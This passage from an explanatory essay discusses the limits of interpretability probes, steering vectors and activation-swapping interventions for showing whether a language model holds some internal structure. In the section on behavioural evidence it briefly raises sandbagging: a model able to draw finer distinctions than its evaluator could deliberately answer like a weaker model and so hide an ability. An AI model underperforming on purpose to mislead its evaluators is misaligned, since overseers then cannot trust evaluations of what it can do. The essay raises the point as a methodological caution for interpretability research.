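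In one 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5, the best method gave a correlation of 0.51 with the theory. It was one of a family of methods that build vectors from the average difference in activations between contrasting answers. Three methods that tune vectors for their effect on the model's output steered the model about as well but gave correlations of only 0.03 to 0.12. Someone who used only those three could have concluded that the model lacked this arrangement of values.

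The 0.51 shows that the arrangement can be recovered from the activations. The figure may partly reflect similar wording in the texts about related values, so it is weaker evidence that the model has values of its own.

### Why a probe that merges representations cannot show absence

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, an October 2026 paper, proves a limit on what any probe can rule out. Let $\phi(s)$ be the model's representation of input $s$, and let $p$ be a probe that reads it. If

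$$p(\phi(s_1)) \neq p(\phi(s_2)),$$

then $\phi(s_1)$ and $\phi(s_2)$ must differ, because a probe cannot give two outputs for the same representation. The reverse inference fails whenever the probe gives the same output for two representations that the model can produce. Mahran calls the groups of inputs that an observer cannot tell apart its partition.

Suppose a layer represents each question with two numbers, and a probe adds them. The probe outputs 7 for both (3, 4) and (4, 3), so its output is the same for two questions that the layer represents differently. A second probe, which subtracts the second number from the first, outputs −1 for the first question and 1 for the second. The sum and the difference together determine both numbers, so if two questions match on both outputs, the layer must represent them identically.

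A probe can therefore show that a representation lacks structure only if it preserves all the information in that representation. Layers in real models contain thousands of numbers, and a probe usually reduces them to a single score, so it usually can't show this.

A near-chance AUC is even weaker evidence that a model lacks internal structure. If a probe gives every question a different score, the model must distinguish between the questions, but the probe's AUC can still be 0.5 because the scores are unrelated to the property of interest.

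GPT-4o answered "no preference" for every pair of countries, but this did not show that it treated the pairs alike internally. Mahran adds that a model able to draw finer distinctions than its evaluator could deliberately answer like a weaker model. Anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability therefore has to assume that the model is not hiding it.

### How much many failed probes show

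Yetman takes a more optimistic view of probes. A single failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent, just as a child's failure to follow the clues in a scavenger hunt doesn't show that an adult would fail. But if every attempted probe fails, Yetman considers this strong evidence of absence, though a later success could overturn that conclusion.

This is compatible with Mahran's theorem, which concerns proof rather than evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the probes would fail for different reasons. Suppose each of five probes has a 40% chance of missing information that is present, and none ever finds information that is absent. If their failures are independent, all five will miss information that is present about 1% of the time, so five failures favour absence by about 100 to 1.

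There may also be a 10% chance that the model stores the information in a form that no linear probe can read, such as the rule based on an odd number of "yes" features. In that case, if all five probes are linear, the ratio falls to about 9 to 1, and more linear probes can't raise it above 10 to 1. Mahran proves a matching result, that an extra observer helps only if it separates a pair of inputs that no other observer separates.

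*Probing Classifiers*, a 2021 review by Belinkov, describes several studies that treat a low probe score as a sign that a property is either missing from the representation or not encoded in a useful way. These are different conclusions. The review also describes studies that compare a probe's score with the best achievable score, for example by training a separate model on the original text. If that model also fails, the property may be hard to predict from the text.

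### A probe that improves without new information

The opposite mistake is to infer structure from a probe's success. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers whose routing signals control how each image passes through the network, for instance which specialised parts process it. Researchers have found that adding these signals to the model's confidence can improve predictions of its errors, and they often infer that routing contains information about errors that the model's output lacks.

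To test the inference, Liang and colleagues kept the real confidence and routing values but replaced the correctness labels with random ones whose probabilities depended only on confidence. Routing therefore added no information about the labels. It still appeared to improve predictions in 308 of 600 evaluations with a small neural network, but in none with a linear probe.

They traced the false improvements to the choice of when to stop training. The software kept the version of each probe with the best accuracy on validation data, but they scored the probes by log loss, which penalises badly judged probabilities. Choosing by accuracy often kept a version of the confidence-only probe from too early in training. In one experiment, they trained every probe for 100 passes through the data. The chosen version of the confidence-only probe came after 18 passes on average when they chose by accuracy,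 and after 56 when they chose by log loss. Choosing by log loss reduced the false improvements from 50 in 120 evaluations to none. In a second implementation of the probe, replacing routing with pure noise also produced false improvements, in 80 of 120 evaluations.

Liang and colleagues prove that a gain can be misleading even with unlimited data and ideal training. In the example with ten yes/no features, a linear predictor went from chance to a perfect score when it received a feature that the original ten already determined. The gain, like any predictability score, depends on the predictor.

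Liang and colleagues implanted a weak signal in the routing data, and the comparison missed it in all 20 trials in each of two settings, even with the stopping rule fixed. A permutation test that preserved the estimated relationship between routing and output detected the signal in 11 trials in one setting and 10 in the other. Finding no gain with the repaired comparison would therefore have been weak evidence that routing carries no extra information.

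### Decodable information that the model does not use

Even a sound probe shows only that information can be extracted from the model's activations. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its success does not show that the model uses that information. Belinkov also reviews work in which researchers trained models on data where a property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' representations.

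This happens because activations preserve many traces of the input. Yetman compares them to a paper map of Toronto, which contains information about the ink at the printing works as well as the streets, although a driver uses only the information about the streets. Yetman counts a state as a representation only if the system can exploit the information and the state helps cause behaviour related to it.

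A model's internal state can also contain information about its errors that its behaviour does not show. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe predicted correctness on factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did, so the stated confidence apparently did not reflect some of the information the probe decoded.

Researchers can test whether a model uses information by changing its activations and observing the output. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which experimenters pushed activations along the directions their probes had found. A separate model then compared pairs of responses and identified the intended difference 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and concept, where guessing would give 50%. Those directions can therefore affect the text, but a large artificial push may have effects that the model's normal activity does not. The test is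 stronger evidence that the directions can influence the output than that the model normally uses them.

In *BACH-V* (2026), probes distinguished between human values when models interpreted the values in the abstract, applied them to events and made decisions. Steering along the probes' directions changed the judgements of events and the decisions, but had no significant effect on the abstract interpretations, although the values could be decoded there too. The models may not have used those directions for abstract interpretation. The steering may also have been too weak or applied in the wrong place, since steering, like probing, can miss structure that is present.

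In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

### What would justify saying that a structure is absent

A claim that a model lacks some internal structure is testable if it specifies the structure, its location and its form. For example, a researcher might claim that the activations in layer 20 do not linearly encode whether a question contains two negations, at least for questions like those in the test. A probe that performs near chance would support this claim if the same procedure reliably detected a planted signal of a relevant size and the confidence interval excluded any AUC large enough to matter. To extend the claim to non-linear encodings, the researcher would need probes that can detect them.

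Showing that the model does not use the number of negations in a question requires an intervention. A researcher could swap the activations at one location between two questions that differ only in that number, and repeat this for many pairs. If the model's answers and their probabilities never change, the model does not depend on that location to tell the questions apart. Another part of the network might carry the same information, so ruling out any use requires swapping activations at several locations together.

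Sometimes the design of a system proves, without any test, that a model lacks a particular internal structure. If software converts all text to lower case before the network receives it, two prompts that differ only in capitalization become the same input, so the network has no information that could distinguish them.

How a model was trained can also strongly support premise 2. Charton and Narayanan's base-27 network was right on fewer than 1% of the numbers whose binary endings it had not learned. Training had rewarded correct answers on hundreds of millions of examples, so a network with a working method for those endings would very probably have used it. It is therefore reasonable to say that the network lacks such a method, even though it has a very regular one for the endings it learned.

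No finite set of tests can support the claim that a model has no internal structure of any kind. Two hundred questions can be divided into two groups in about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ ways, and each division corresponds to a property that some part of the model might track. A layer usually has far more than 200 numbers, and if the activations for the 200 questions are linearly independent, a linear probe can reproduce any of these divisions exactly. A researcher who claims that a property is absent must therefore show that probes fail to predict it on new questions, and must repeat the test for each property and each form in which the model might store it.

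Taken literally, the unrestricted claim is also false of any trained network. The network's fixed weights determine the probability of every answer it can give, and this fixed rule is a regularity in the process even if the network's errors look like coin tosses.
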